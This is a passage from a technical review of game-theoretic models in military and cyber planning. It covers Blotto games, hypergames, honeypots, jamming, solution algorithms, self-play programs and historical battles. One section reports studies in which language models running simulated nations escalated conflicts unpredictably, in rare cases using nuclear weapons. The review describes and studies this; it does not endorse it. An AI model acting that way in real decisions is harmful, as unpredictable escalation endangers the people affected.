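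### Troops who may refuse orders

The players who lack information in these models are usually the commanders. Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn (2026), in *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence*, ask what happens when the troops judge their own danger. An attacking general and a defending general each divide their troops between two battlefields. Each defending soldier can capture one attacking soldier, and the attacking side wins a battlefield if at least one of its soldiers gets through. Attacking soldiers refuse orders if they think their chance of capture is above a threshold, which is the same for all of them.

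Suppose each side has two soldiers, and each general chooses the splits 2–0, 1–1 and 0–2 with equal probability. One day the attacker sends one soldier to each battlefield and the defender sends both to the left battlefield. The table shows what the attacking soldiers do if their threshold is 0.52.

| What the soldiers know | Chance of capture, as they see it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often each general uses each split | 5/9 | Both refuse |
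| Both generals' splits that day, but not their own posting | 1/2 | Both attack |
| The splits and their own posting | 1 on the left, 0 on the right | Only the one on the right attacks |

When soldiers know only the generals' odds, the game has no equilibrium for any threshold from 1/2 up to 2/3. For example, the threshold might be 0.6. If the attacker uses the 1–1 split one time in three, as in the ordinary game, the defender can always use 1–1 too, which makes the chance of capture 2/3, and every soldier refuses. To keep its soldiers obedient whatever the defender does, the attacker can use 1–1 at most one time in five. The defender can then hold both battlefields 40 per cent of the time by sending both its soldiers to one of them, chosen at random, but the most it can guarantee itself is a one-in-three chance of doing so. An equilibrium would require these two probabilities to be equal.

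The minimax theorem does not apply, because a tiny change in either general's odds can make every soldier refuse at once. If the threshold is below 1/2, the defender can force the soldiers to refuse. If it is 2/3 or higher, the attacker can safely use its ordinary strategy.

If a general has already decided to tell the soldiers the day's splits, whether to tell them their postings as well depends on how much risk they will accept. Suppose four soldiers attack two defenders, who can capture at most half of them. If the soldiers will accept only a 40 per cent risk, telling them their postings can only help the attacker, because some will learn that they are safe. If they will accept 60 per cent, telling them can only help the defender, because those on the more dangerous battlefield may refuse.

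No such rule holds for the choice between telling soldiers the day's splits and telling them only the odds. For thresholds from 1/2 up to 2/3, telling them only the odds favours the defender when each side has two soldiers and the attacker when each has three. Real soldiers are also unlikely to know their general's exact odds, and Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome could depend on how the soldiers form their beliefs.

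### When the two sides see different games

In the models described so far, each side may be unsure of some facts but knows what the possibilities are. Hypergames, which Peter Bennett introduced in the 1970s, drop that assumption. Each side has its own picture of the game, and the pictures can differ on who is playing, what they can do or what they want.

Suppose an attacker can come by the coast, the valley or the forest, and a defender can block one route. The defender believes the forest is impassable, so it blocks the coast or the valley with equal probability and expects half of all attacks to succeed. The actual result depends on what each side knows about the other's beliefs about the routes.

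| What each side knows | What the attacker does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker does not know of the defender's mistake | Picks one of the three routes at random | 2/3 |
| The attacker knows of it | Takes the forest | 1 |
| The defender has found its mistake, and the attacker does not know this | Takes the forest, where the defender is waiting | 0 |

*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) gives a similar example, a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know that scissors is allowed. The survey compares this game to a 1979 hypergame study of the fall of France.

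The attacker in the forest example must also consider that its beliefs about the defender may be out of date. One hypergame method scores a plan by taking a weighted average of its result if the attacker's beliefs are right and its worst result. The weight on the worst result, g, is called the fear of being outguessed. Taking the forest scores (1 − g) × 1 + g × 0 = 1 − g. Picking a route at random scores 2/3 whatever the defender does. The attacker should therefore take the forest only if g is below 1/3.

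O'Neill objected to hypergames because games of incomplete information already cover misunderstood goals. Trencsenyi and colleagues reply that probabilistic models only partly explain why players see a situation differently, and that hypergames can also represent disagreements about which actions are available. Hypergames traditionally rank outcomes instead of giving them numerical payoffs, which spares the analyst some difficult estimates.

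The forest example partly supports O'Neill. Suppose the defender instead thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the attacker can cross the forest. Its best choice is still to leave the forest open, and it would start to block it only if that chance exceeded 1/3. An ordinary incomplete-information game therefore predicts the same deployment as the hypergame. But this defender expects 60 per cent of attacks to succeed, because it has allowed for the forest, while the defender in the hypergame expects 50 per cent and is taken by surprise.

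To reproduce the surprise, the modeller would have to let the defender assign the forest route zero probability while the attacker knows it exists. Incomplete-information games allow this, but only by dropping the usual assumption that both sides start from the same prior. O'Neill is therefore right about misunderstood goals, but hypergames are at least the more natural way to describe options that one side has never thought of.

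In practice, hypergames and incomplete-information games have become more alike. Trencsenyi and colleagues examined 49 papers that use hypergames to guide a player's decisions. Nearly half were purely theoretical, and nine of the 15 most practical used simplified hypergames. Some assign probabilities to the opponent's possible views, much as an incomplete-information game does.

### Decoys and hidden flaws in cyber defence

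Cybersecurity is the most active field for these hypergame models, many of which deal with decoys. A common decoy is the honeypot, a machine that looks useful but exists only to catch or study intruders. Suppose a network has n real machines and k decoys. The attacker gains G from breaking into a real machine and loses L if it breaks into a decoy, because it reveals its methods. It can test a machine before attacking. A real machine passes the test with probability a, and a decoy passes with probability b. If the attacker strikes a random machine among those that pass, attacking is worthwhile when

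n × a × G > k × b × L.

The table shows how many decoys are needed to deter an attacker when n is 10, G is 5 and L is 20.

| Situation | Real machines that pass | Decoys that pass | Decoys needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker cannot test | All | All | 3 |
| The attacker has a good test | 90% | 20% | 12 |
| The defender makes the decoys more convincing | 90% | 50% | 5 |
| The defender makes real machines look like decoys | 30% | 20% | 4 |

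When an attacker has a good test for decoys, the defender can avoid most of the extra decoys it would otherwise need by making its existing ones more convincing or by making its real machines look like decoys.

Deterrence works only if the attacker knows that there are decoys. If the defender keeps three decoys secret, an attacker who cannot test machines will strike and hit a decoy 3 times in 13. The defender then catches some intruders but suffers more attacks. Whether to announce the decoys depends on how the value of catching intruders compares with the damage done by those who reach a real machine.

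Attackers may also have secrets, such as a zero-day, which is a software flaw that the maker does not know about. A zero-day is valuable because nobody has fixed it, but using it may reveal it. Suppose an attacker could use one now for a gain of 10 or save it for an operation in six months that would be worth 15. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that someone else will find and fix the flaw, waiting is worth 0.95⁶ × 15 = 11.0, so the attacker should wait. If a rival may also know of the flaw and use it first, the monthly risk might rise to 10 per cent. Waiting is then worth only 8.0, so the attacker should use the flaw now, just as a duellist fires earlier for fear that the opponent will fire first.

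### Transmitter against jammer

A radio transmitter tries to get a message past a jammer by keeping its choice of channel secret. Suppose it has one fast channel that carries 6 units of data per second and two slow ones that carry 3 each, and the jammer can block one channel at a time. If the transmitter always uses the fast channel, the jammer blocks it and nothing gets through.

The transmitter should use each channel with a probability inversely proportional to its speed, which is 1/5 for the fast channel and 2/5 for each slow one. It would send an average of 3.6 units per second without jamming, and blocking any one channel reduces this by 1.2, to 2.4. The jammer should block the fast channel 60 per cent of the time and each slow one 20 per cent. Every channel then gives the transmitter an average of 2.4, so it cannot do better by changing how often it uses each one.

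This assumes that the jammer cannot detect which channel is in use. Suppose instead that it can find the right channel and retune in 2 milliseconds. If the transmitter stays on each channel for 10 milliseconds, only a fifth of the data gets through when the jammer guesses wrong, and the average falls to 0.48. If the transmitter changes channel every 4 milliseconds, the average is 1.2. If it changes every 2 milliseconds, the average is back to 2.4, because the transmitter has moved on by the time the jammer has retuned.

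The transmitter may also not know whether there is a jammer. If a jammer is present with probability π, always using the fast channel gives an average of 6 − 6π, and spreading transmissions over all three channels gives 3.6 − 1.2π. The transmitter should stay on the fast channel if π is below 1/2 and use all three if it is higher.

As long as the transmitter thinks jamming is unlikely, it stays on the fast channel, where a jammer that has not yet revealed itself can block everything. Once the jammer attacks, the transmitter spreads its transmissions across channels, and 2.4 units per second get through. The jammer therefore has a reason to listen quietly and save its first attack for an important message.

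### What the extra realism costs

Adding private information to a game quickly increases the number of strategy combinations. In the model by Zhuang and colleagues, the attacker has eight strategies in a single period and each of the two types of defender has six, giving 8 × 6 × 6 = 288 combinations. If the attacker never learns what the defences were, two periods give 82,944 combinations and three give about 24 million. Zhuang and colleagues went no further than three periods for this version.

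They also had to simplify the problem, so their program searches only for equilibria without randomization. They concede that they might have found more secrecy and deception if they had allowed it. In the version where the attacker sees past defences, the program rounds the attacker's beliefs to steps of 0.01. When there are several equilibria, it picks one with the highest total payoff for both sides, although enemies have no reason to cooperate to reach it.

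A model with private information also needs assumptions that a complete-information model does not. The modeller has to choose the list of types and the prior, and decide what a player will believe after a signal that no type was expected to send. The modeller usually also assumes that both sides know the prior. These are all hard to observe, and a wrong prior can distort the results as much as a wrong payoff.

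The modeller can limit that harm by finding the point at which the recommendation changes. In the example of the raider and the thief, the defender only needs to know whether the probability of a raider is above 1/4. If the plausible estimates are all above 1/4 or all below it, the uncertainty does not affect where the guard should go. If some are above and some below, guarding the larger site three times in four limits the expected loss to 0.75 against either type.

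## Solving the game

The right method depends mainly on the size of the game and on whether it is zero-sum. Small or very regular games can be solved exactly, but large ones can usually only be solved approximately, and the modeller has to find out how good the approximation is.

### Formulas and linear programmes

A closed-form solution is exact under the model's assumptions and shows how the answer changes with each input. The General Lotto game has one for any budgets and battlefield values, but Paarporn and Marden note that Colonel Blotto has one only in special cases.

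Linear programming can solve any two-player zero-sum game whose payoffs fit in a table. It finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Let aᵢⱼ be the row player's payoff when it plays row i and the opponent plays column j, and let xᵢ be the probability of row i. The row player's programme is

maximize v, subject to

sum over i of xᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j,

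sum over i of xᵢ = 1, and xᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The first constraint ensures that the row player can expect a payoff of at least v whatever the opponent does. Suppose a patrol boat takes one of three routes and a smuggler lands at one of three beaches. The table gives the chance that the boat catches the smuggler.

| | Beach A | Beach B | Beach C |
|---|---|---|---|
| North route | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
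| Centre route | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| South route | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The boat maximizes v subject to

0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ v,

0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.3x₃ ≥ v,

0.1x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.7x₃ ≥ v,

with probabilities that add up to 1. Try a plan that never uses the centre route and makes beaches B and C equally risky. Then 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₃ = 0.1x₁ + 0.7x₃, so x₁ and x₃ are both 1/2 and v is 0.4. The smuggler's own programme confirms that this is the best plan. If it lands at B three times in four and at C otherwise, the north and south routes each catch it 40 per cent of the time and the centre route 35 per cent, so no plan can do better than 40.

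The centre is the best fixed route because it guarantees 30 per cent, compared with 10 for each of the others, but the best mixed strategy never uses it. A planner who first looked for good fixed routes and then randomized among them could easily miss that strategy.

The size of the table makes the game hard to solve. A defender with ten guards and 100 sites has about 17 trillion possible deployments, and each would need its own row.

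### Working backwards through a tree

If the players take turns and see all earlier moves, the modeller can solve the game by working backwards from the last move, as in the deterrence game between a challenger and a defender. This method, backward induction, gives an exact solution for the options in the game tree.

Jerome Bracken's model of nuclear war probably had the largest game tree anyone had solved by brute force when O'Neill described it in 1990. It has twelve stages. Each side divides its missiles among attacks on population, attacks on military targets and a reserve, and decides how much of its missile defence to hold back. The tree has 20 million paths, and a Cray supercomputer took about three minutes to solve it.

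Twenty million paths over twelve stages allows only about four options at each stage, which is very coarse for dividing an arsenal. Eight options would produce about 69 billion paths, and the same computer would have needed a week.

If both sides choose simultaneously at each stage, as in the daily allocation of aircraft, every point in the tree becomes a table of payoffs, which the modeller solves by linear programming. O'Neill notes that this method always finds the optimum but works only for games with fewer stages.

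### Several types of attacker

In a Stackelberg game with one type of attacker, the defender can solve one linear programme for each target. Each programme finds the best coverage that makes the attacker choose that target, and the defender uses the best result. With several types, this method needs one programme for each combination of targets that the types might choose.

The game with a raider and a thief has two attacker types and two sites, which makes four cases. In the table, the chance that the attacker is a raider is 20 per cent.

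| Site the raider strikes | Site the thief strikes | Chance p of guarding the larger site | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Larger | 1/4 or less | 2.25 |
| Larger | Lesser | Between 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.65 |
| Lesser | Lesser | 3/4 or more | 0.75 |
| Lesser | Larger | Impossible | – |

The defender takes the second case, with p = 1/4. With five types and ten targets there would be 100,000 cases. An integer programme puts them all into one problem, using variables that can only be 0 or 1. Let zₖⱼ be 1 if type k strikes target j, πₖ the probability of type k, and M a very large number. Write Dⱼ(x) and Aₖⱼ(x) for the defender's and type k's expected payoffs from an attack on target j under coverage x. The defender solves

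maximize the sum over k of πₖdₖ, subject to

dₖ ≤ Dⱼ(x) + M(1 − zₖⱼ),

0 ≤ aₖ − Aₖⱼ(x) ≤ M(1 − zₖⱼ),

with exactly one zₖⱼ equal to 1 for each type.

When zₖⱼ is 1, the first constraint sets dₖ to the defender's payoff when type k attacks target j, and the second requires that target to give type k its highest payoff, aₖ. When zₖⱼ is 0, M is large enough that the upper limits have no effect.

The solver discards groups of cases once it can show that none of them contains a better plan than the best found so far. If it finishes, the best plan found is optimal for the model. If the modeller stops it early, it still gives a limit on how much better another plan could be. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

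ARMOR solves a game of this kind. IRIS involved thousands of air marshals and tens of thousands of flights, so Pita and colleagues needed new methods that exploit the structure of the schedules.

### Large Blotto games

In a Colonel Blotto game with ten battlefields and 100 troops per side, each side can divide its force in about 4.3 trillion ways. In 2016, Ahmadinejad and co-authors showed how to solve such games without listing every division. Because the payoffs add up across battlefields, the expected result depends only on the probability that each side sends a given number of troops to a given battlefield. With ten battlefields and 101 possible troop numbers (0 to 100), that takes 1,010 probabilities per side.

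Some sets of probabilities do not match any plan that stays within the budget. The algorithm therefore proposes a set, and a subroutine either accepts it or returns a constraint that it breaks. The subroutine has to find the best division of troops when every number of troops on every battlefield has a known score. It does this one battlefield at a time:

best(k, t) = maximum over j of [best(k − 1, t − j) + score of j troops on battlefield k],

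where best(k, t) is the highest total score from t troops on the first k battlefields. This takes about 50,000 steps here. The method finds an exact equilibrium, in a time that grows only polynomially with the numbers of troops and battlefields. The shortcut fails if the value of one battlefield depends on who wins another, because the 1,010 probabilities no longer determine the expected result.

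### Why zero-sum games are easier

In a two-player zero-sum game, each side can solve its own linear programme without knowing what the other will do. In other games, the odds one player uses to make the other indifferent depend on the other's payoffs, so the modeller has to find both strategies together.

The hard part of solving a two-player game is finding which strategies each player uses with positive probability. Once the modeller knows these, they can find the probabilities by solving a set of linear equations and inequalities. But if each player has 20 strategies, each has more than a million possible combinations, so there are about a trillion pairs to check.

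Li, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games*, report that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, even in two-player games that are not zero-sum and three-player games that are. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but finding it may require following an extremely long path. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class. This is a worst-case result, and many small games that are not zero-sum are easy to solve.

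A correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium when the modeller can list the payoffs. A coordinator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its own action, and no player gains by disobeying alone. This could suit allied forces with a common headquarters, but enemies rarely have a coordinator that both would trust.

### Simulated payoffs and growing games

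Modellers often have a simulation of the battle but no formula for the payoffs. Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses the simulation to fill in a table of payoffs. The modeller picks a few strategies for each side, such as three doctrines for air defence and three for attack, simulates every pairing many times, and solves the resulting game.

With 400 runs for each of the nine pairings, each estimated chance of success has a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points. If every estimate is within 5 points of the true value, the resulting strategy guarantees a chance of success at most 10 points below the best that any strategy in that game could guarantee. But this bound does not account for doctrines that the modeller left out.

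The double-oracle method adds the missing strategies step by step. It solves a small game, finds each side's best reply from the full list of strategies, adds those replies and solves again. The table shows the method applied to the patrol boat and the smuggler.

| Options in the small game | Boat's plan | Smuggler's plan | Boat is sure of | Boat can get at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre; A | Centre | A | 30% | 90% |
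| Centre, north; A, B | North | B | 10% | 50% |
| Centre, north; A, B, C | Centre 2/3, north 1/3 | B 2/3, C 1/3 | 37% | 43% |
| All | North 1/2, south 1/2 | B 3/4, C 1/4 | 40% | 40% |

The fourth column shows the boat's result against the smuggler's best reply, and the last column shows the best result any route gets against the smuggler's plan. The method can stop when the two results are equal. A modeller who stopped after the second round would have a worse plan than at the start, because the north route does well against beaches A and B but leaves C almost unguarded.

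Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend this to games too large for computing an exact best reply. A learning program plays many simulated games against the opponent's current mix of strategies to look for a good reply. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) points out that every round requires solving a whole learning problem, and that there may be many rounds. The guarantee is also weaker, because a better reply may exist even if the program fails to find one.

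### Learning by self-play

In self-play, a program improves by playing against itself. The simplest version can keep cycling through the same strategies. In the two-target game, if the defender guards the larger site, the attacker learns to strike the smaller one. The defender then moves the guard there, the attacker returns to the larger site, and neither settles on the right odds for choosing each site.

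Fictitious play, an old remedy, has each side reply to the average of the other's past strategies. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages approach an equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimization usually reaches one faster. At each decision point, it tracks how much better each action would have done and shifts towards those that would have done better. Newer programs use policy-gradient methods, which make winning actions more likely after each batch of games. They also reward randomness and limit the size of each change, which helps prevent cycling.

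Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five games in about 7,000 training runs. The three standard policy-gradient methods did best, and PSRO was mostly uncompetitive. They tested only the original version of PSRO, and four of the five games were variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves, so the results do not show which method is best for a military problem.

The strongest results on military-style games also come from self-play. Stratego is a board wargame in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which was designed to approximate a Nash equilibrium and reached the level of human experts. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated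 player in the game's history. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with at least $3 million for DeepNash.

Generals.io is an online game in which two armies expand across a grid, see only the area near their own territory and try to capture each other's general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program on the game for seven days, using four graphics processors and rewarding it only for winning (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*). Fan and Farina (2026) improved the self-play learning method and tested it on three games small enough to measure the distance from equilibrium exactly (*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*).

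| Game | Result | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Stratego | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Niemeijer | Not reported |
| Barrage Stratego, with 8 pieces a side | 31 wins, 5 draws and 14 losses against Niemeijer | Not reported |
| Generals.io | 946 wins in 1,147 rated games; 189–67 and 32–18 against the two top-rated humans | Not reported |
| Liar's dice and hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex | – | More than 15% less exploitable than tuned rival methods |

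These results are superhuman, but they do not show that the programs are close to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock beats every opponent who always plays scissors but loses to one who plays paper. The Stratego match was a fairly hard test, because Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned extra money for each win. He did not find a winning strategy, but another opponent might.

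Ataraxos also looks ahead during play by simulating how the game might continue. When Sokota and colleagues removed the rule that keeps its choices close to its trained strategy, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it had without looking ahead. Without the rule, the search exploited habits of its simulated opponent that other players did not share. A military planner who optimizes against one simulated enemy runs the same risk.

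Self-play also needs a fast and accurate simulator. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion game steps, which would take about 6,600 years in a combat simulation that ran at one second per step. The rules of Stratego are exact, but a combat simulation contains guesses about weapons and people, and the program will learn to exploit any errors in those guesses.

### Language models as players

Researchers have also had language models make the decisions in a game. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of the same model ran eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

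*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 1,535 short scenarios, some about military escalation. Each scenario describes one decision in a simple two-player game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt. In one, a defence minister has to choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival faces the same choice.

In 39 per cent of cases, the language models did not choose the action that was best for both sides together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus chose it 98 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. Changes to the game, such as adding a mediator, improved the results by up to 31 per cent.

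A low score here does not mean poor strategic reasoning, because the only equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is for both sides to defect. Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always defected, which is the equilibrium strategy, while Claude 4.5 Opus nearly always cooperated.

In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025) had four older LLMs play a one-shot zero-sum game and a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in five languages. They told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The players' payoffs varied with the assigned personality and, unexpectedly, with the language.

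A game has the same solution whether it is described in French or Vietnamese. A solution also comes with a proof, or at least a measurement, that no player can gain much by changing strategy. A language model's choice comes with neither, so it is an observation of behaviour, like a volunteer's choice in an experiment. An analyst can still measure how good the choices are. Suppose a language model is asked many times to place the guard in the two-target game and picks the larger site nine times in ten. An attacker who knows this can cause an expected loss of 0.9, compared with 0.75 in equilibrium.

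### Checking a solution

Exploitability measures how much a worst-case opponent could gain. For a pair of strategies x and y in a two-player zero-sum game, Rudolph and colleagues define it as

[max over x′ of E(x′, y) − min over y′ of E(x, y′)] / 2,

where E is the first player's expected payoff. It is zero only at an equilibrium. In the third round of the patrol example it is (0.433 − 0.367)/2, or about 0.03. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an exploitability of 0.1 means that the worst-case opponent wins 55 per cent of games without draws. A percentage improvement says little without the starting point. A 15 per cent cut from 0.20, for instance, would lower that opponent's share of wins only from 60 to 58.5 per cent.

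When a game is too large for this calculation, the modeller can hold the strategy fixed and train a new opponent to beat it. The strongest possible opponent would gain at least as much as the trained one, so the test can reveal a weakness but cannot rule one out.

A second check is to change the inputs and solve the game again. Suppose the centre route catches a smuggler at beach B 40 per cent of the time instead of 30. The boat should now take the centre route 80 per cent of the time and the north route the rest of the time. The recommendation changes completely, but the value of the game rises only from 0.40 to 0.42, and the old plan still guarantees 0.40. The opposite mistake is worse, because the new plan guarantees only 0.34 if the true figure is 30 per cent. Readers of a study should therefore ask both whether the recommendation changes and how much the recommended plan loses when an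 input is wrong.

The third check is for a local optimum, a plan that no small change would improve, even though a very different plan would be better. Suppose a commander's guaranteed payoff depends on the share of aircraft sent against enemy airfields as follows.

| Share sent against airfields | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed payoff | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

A program that starts at 0 and tries small changes will stay there, with a payoff of 5 instead of 8. The air-war programme TAC CONTENDER had a similar weakness. It used Lagrange multipliers, which assign a value to each unit of a limited resource, to find a plan that no small reallocation would improve. James Falk showed by counterexample in 1973 that the resulting strategy might not be optimal. O'Neill reports that early models of nuclear war used the same technique and also guaranteed only a local optimum.

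The modeller can make this error less likely by starting the search from many different plans, or by solving a smaller version of the game exhaustively and comparing the answers. In a zero-sum game, the modeller can also compute the best result any plan could get against the opponent's proposed strategy. No better plan exists if that result equals what the recommended plan guarantees, as in the patrol boat example, where both are 40 per cent.

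## Testing the models against behaviour and events

A plan can pass every mathematical check and still fail against a real enemy, because the checks only compare it with other plans in the same model. Evidence from outside the model can show whether opponents behave as the model predicts and whether planners who use it make better decisions. A model can predict opponents badly and still improve decisions. In the two-target game, for example, guarding the larger site three times in four limits the expected loss to 0.75 even if the attacker behaves nothing like the equilibrium. A model can also predict an opponent correctly without improving the decision, if the commander would have made the same choice without it.

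### People playing Colonel Blotto

In *An experimental investigation of Colonel Blotto games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2013) had pairs of volunteers with unequal resources compete for several battlefields, with each volunteer trying to win as many as possible. The larger force always won a battlefield in the "auction" version, but only had the better chance of winning it in the "lottery" version.

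In the auction version, the theory predicts that the weaker side will abandon some battlefields at random and the stronger side will send varying amounts to all of them. In the lottery version, it predicts that both sides will spread their resources evenly. The volunteers behaved as predicted in both versions.

The contrast between the versions is the most persuasive part of the result, because habit might explain why weaker players concentrated their forces but not why they spread out when the rule for winning changed.

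An earlier version of the paper, *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), reported support for "all major theoretical predictions". The published version reports support only for the main qualitative ones, which is a weaker claim because a player can follow the right pattern with the wrong probabilities. Suppose each side has to keep to its budget only on average, and the stronger side has 3 units per battlefield and the weaker side 2. The weaker side should leave a third of the battlefields empty. If it left half of them empty and spread its amounts evenly between zero and 8 on the rest, an opponent who noticed could cut the weaker side's share of the value from 33 to 31 per cent, so in this case following the right pattern matters much more than getting the probabilities exactly right.

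Arad and Rubinstein ran a much larger test, an online tournament, in *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*. Each entrant divided 120 troops among six battlefields and used the same allocation against the other entrants. *Colonel Blotto's Top Secret Files*, an earlier paper on the tournaments, reports 6,500 players from two diverse populations.

There are about 235 million ways to divide 120 troops among six battlefields, too many for anyone to compare. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that players instead decide on one feature of their plan at a time, trying on each to stay a step ahead of what they expect others to do. A player might first choose how many battlefields to concentrate on, and then send 31 troops instead of 30 to beat opponents who like round numbers. The researchers also measured response times to help interpret the players' reasoning. When later experimenters had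 people play in teams and discuss their moves in writing, almost all of them reasoned about features in this way.

This process is very different from drawing a plan at random from an equilibrium, but the tournament was not a clean test of equilibrium play. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) points out that the standard solutions assume one side or the other always wins a tied battlefield, whereas in the tournament both sides lost it. Two players who each sent 20 troops to every battlefield would both score nothing, so one side's loss was not always the other's gain.

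A tournament also rewards players for exploiting other people's mistakes. Suppose every other entrant sends 20 troops to each of the six battlefields. A player who sends 24 to five of them and none to the sixth wins five. The standard equilibrium plan, which sends each battlefield a random number between 0 and 40, wins about three. An entrant who correctly predicted the others' habits therefore had good reason not to play the equilibrium.

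The experiments suggest that people can respond sensibly to the rules of a Blotto game while still being predictable in some ways. A commander could look for such habits in an opponent and avoid showing any by using a random device to choose the plan. But the volunteers knew the rules and the budgets and risked very little, so their choices are only indirect evidence about generals. The same caution applies to the laboratory security games that led PROTECT's designers to assume an attacker who makes mistakes.

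### The Bismarck Sea

The two battles Haywood analysed became the best-known historical examples of military game theory. In the Bismarck Sea case, General George Kenney, the Allied air commander, had to decide where to concentrate the search for a Japanese convoy bound for Lae in New Guinea. The convoy could sail north or south of New Britain. According to Bainbridge, it could not split up, because the Japanese had too few armed escorts. Worse weather in the north made ships harder to find there. In the usual version of the game, the payoff is the number of days on which the Allies could bomb the convoy.

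| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Search mainly in the north | 2 | 2 |
| Search mainly in the south | 1 | 3 |

The northern route never exposes the convoy to more bombing than the southern one, and exposes it to less if the Allies search in the south. The Japanese should therefore sail north, and Kenney should search there. Both sides did so, and the convoy lost all eight of its transports and four of its eight destroyers.

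The Japanese commander chose the better route according to the table, but still suffered a disaster. The table omits the option of landing the troops elsewhere, and it counts days of bombing without measuring how much damage each day would do. In January 1943, Allied aircraft flew 416 sorties against an earlier convoy and sank only two ships. By March, they had better methods of low-level attack. A planner who relied on January's results could have correctly identified the safer route but badly underestimated the danger of sailing at all.

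### Avranches

Haywood's other case was the American breakout from Normandy in August 1944. American forces were moving through a narrow gap at Avranches, and General Omar Bradley had to decide what to do with his reserve. The German commander, Günther von Kluge, could attack west to close the gap or withdraw east. The table ranks the outcomes for the Americans from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| | Germans attack | Germans withdraw |
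|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the gap | 2 | 3 |
| Send the reserve east | 1 | 5 |
| Hold the reserve for a day | 6 | 4 |

US doctrine told a commander to choose based on what the enemy was able to do. Here that means holding the reserve, which gives a result of at least 4. Haywood thought the doctrine conservative and argued that game theory could show the risk of acting on an estimate of the enemy's intentions instead. Sending the reserve east because he expected a withdrawal would get Bradley 5 instead of 4 if he was right, but 1 instead of 6 if he was wrong.

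In the familiar story, Bradley held the reserve, the Germans attacked, and his foresight led to the defeat of their Seventh Army. O'Neill, citing Ravid, reports that this story was invented to protect a military secret. Documents released later showed that the Allies had intercepted Hitler's message to his general, whereas the game assumed that Bradley had to choose without knowing the German plan.

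Historians disagree about how much the intercepts helped. Richard Overy wrote that they revealed the time of the attack and allowed Bradley to place forces in its path. A blog article, *The Mortain counterattack* (2013), disputes this using the British official intelligence history. The codebreakers sent an emergency signal naming Mortain as a target at 20:01 on 6 August and a fuller one at 00:11 on 7 August. The attack began just after midnight, and the article concludes that this left no time to redeploy.

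But according to Military History Now's *Ultra and Overlord* (2019), the codebreakers also intercepted Hitler's order on 9 August to continue the attack, even though the units involved risked encirclement. Hitler had sent it by radio because he no longer trusted the telephone lines after the July attempt on his life. The intercepts therefore cannot explain where American troops stood on the first night, but they could have helped Bradley decide what to do over the next few days.

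If Bradley knew the German decision before making his own, the game was sequential. In a later book on military campaigns, Thompson describes Bradley as the second mover, reacting to Hitler's attack. With the ranks in the table, Bradley would hold the reserve if the Germans attacked, for a result of 6, and send it east if they withdrew, for a result of 5. A German commander who knew that the Allies could read his orders should therefore have withdrawn. Hitler did not know this, so a better model would give the two sides different beliefs about which game they were playing.

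The model also has the wrong German player, because it gives Kluge a choice between attack and withdrawal that Hitler had already made. According to the US Army's official history (chapter "The Mortain Counterattack"), Hitler ordered the attack on 2 August and left the planning to Kluge. By 6 August, Hitler had turned the original idea into a much more ambitious scheme that Kluge had not imagined.

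### Why a good fit is weak evidence

The Avranches game fitted the false story well, so such a fit is weak evidence for a model. The game does not narrow the possibilities to one outcome. Holding the reserve is better than reinforcing the gap whatever the Germans do, so reinforcement is ruled out. In every combination of the remaining choices, one side would do better by switching, so both must randomize in equilibrium. Any of the four remaining outcomes can then occur, and the game would have fitted each of them.

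The Bismarck Sea game predicts one of four possible outcomes, but a much simpler rule predicts the same one. Under that rule, a convoy commander who wants to hide in bad weather sails north, and a searcher who expects this looks there. Only a case in which the two predict different choices could support the game over the rule.

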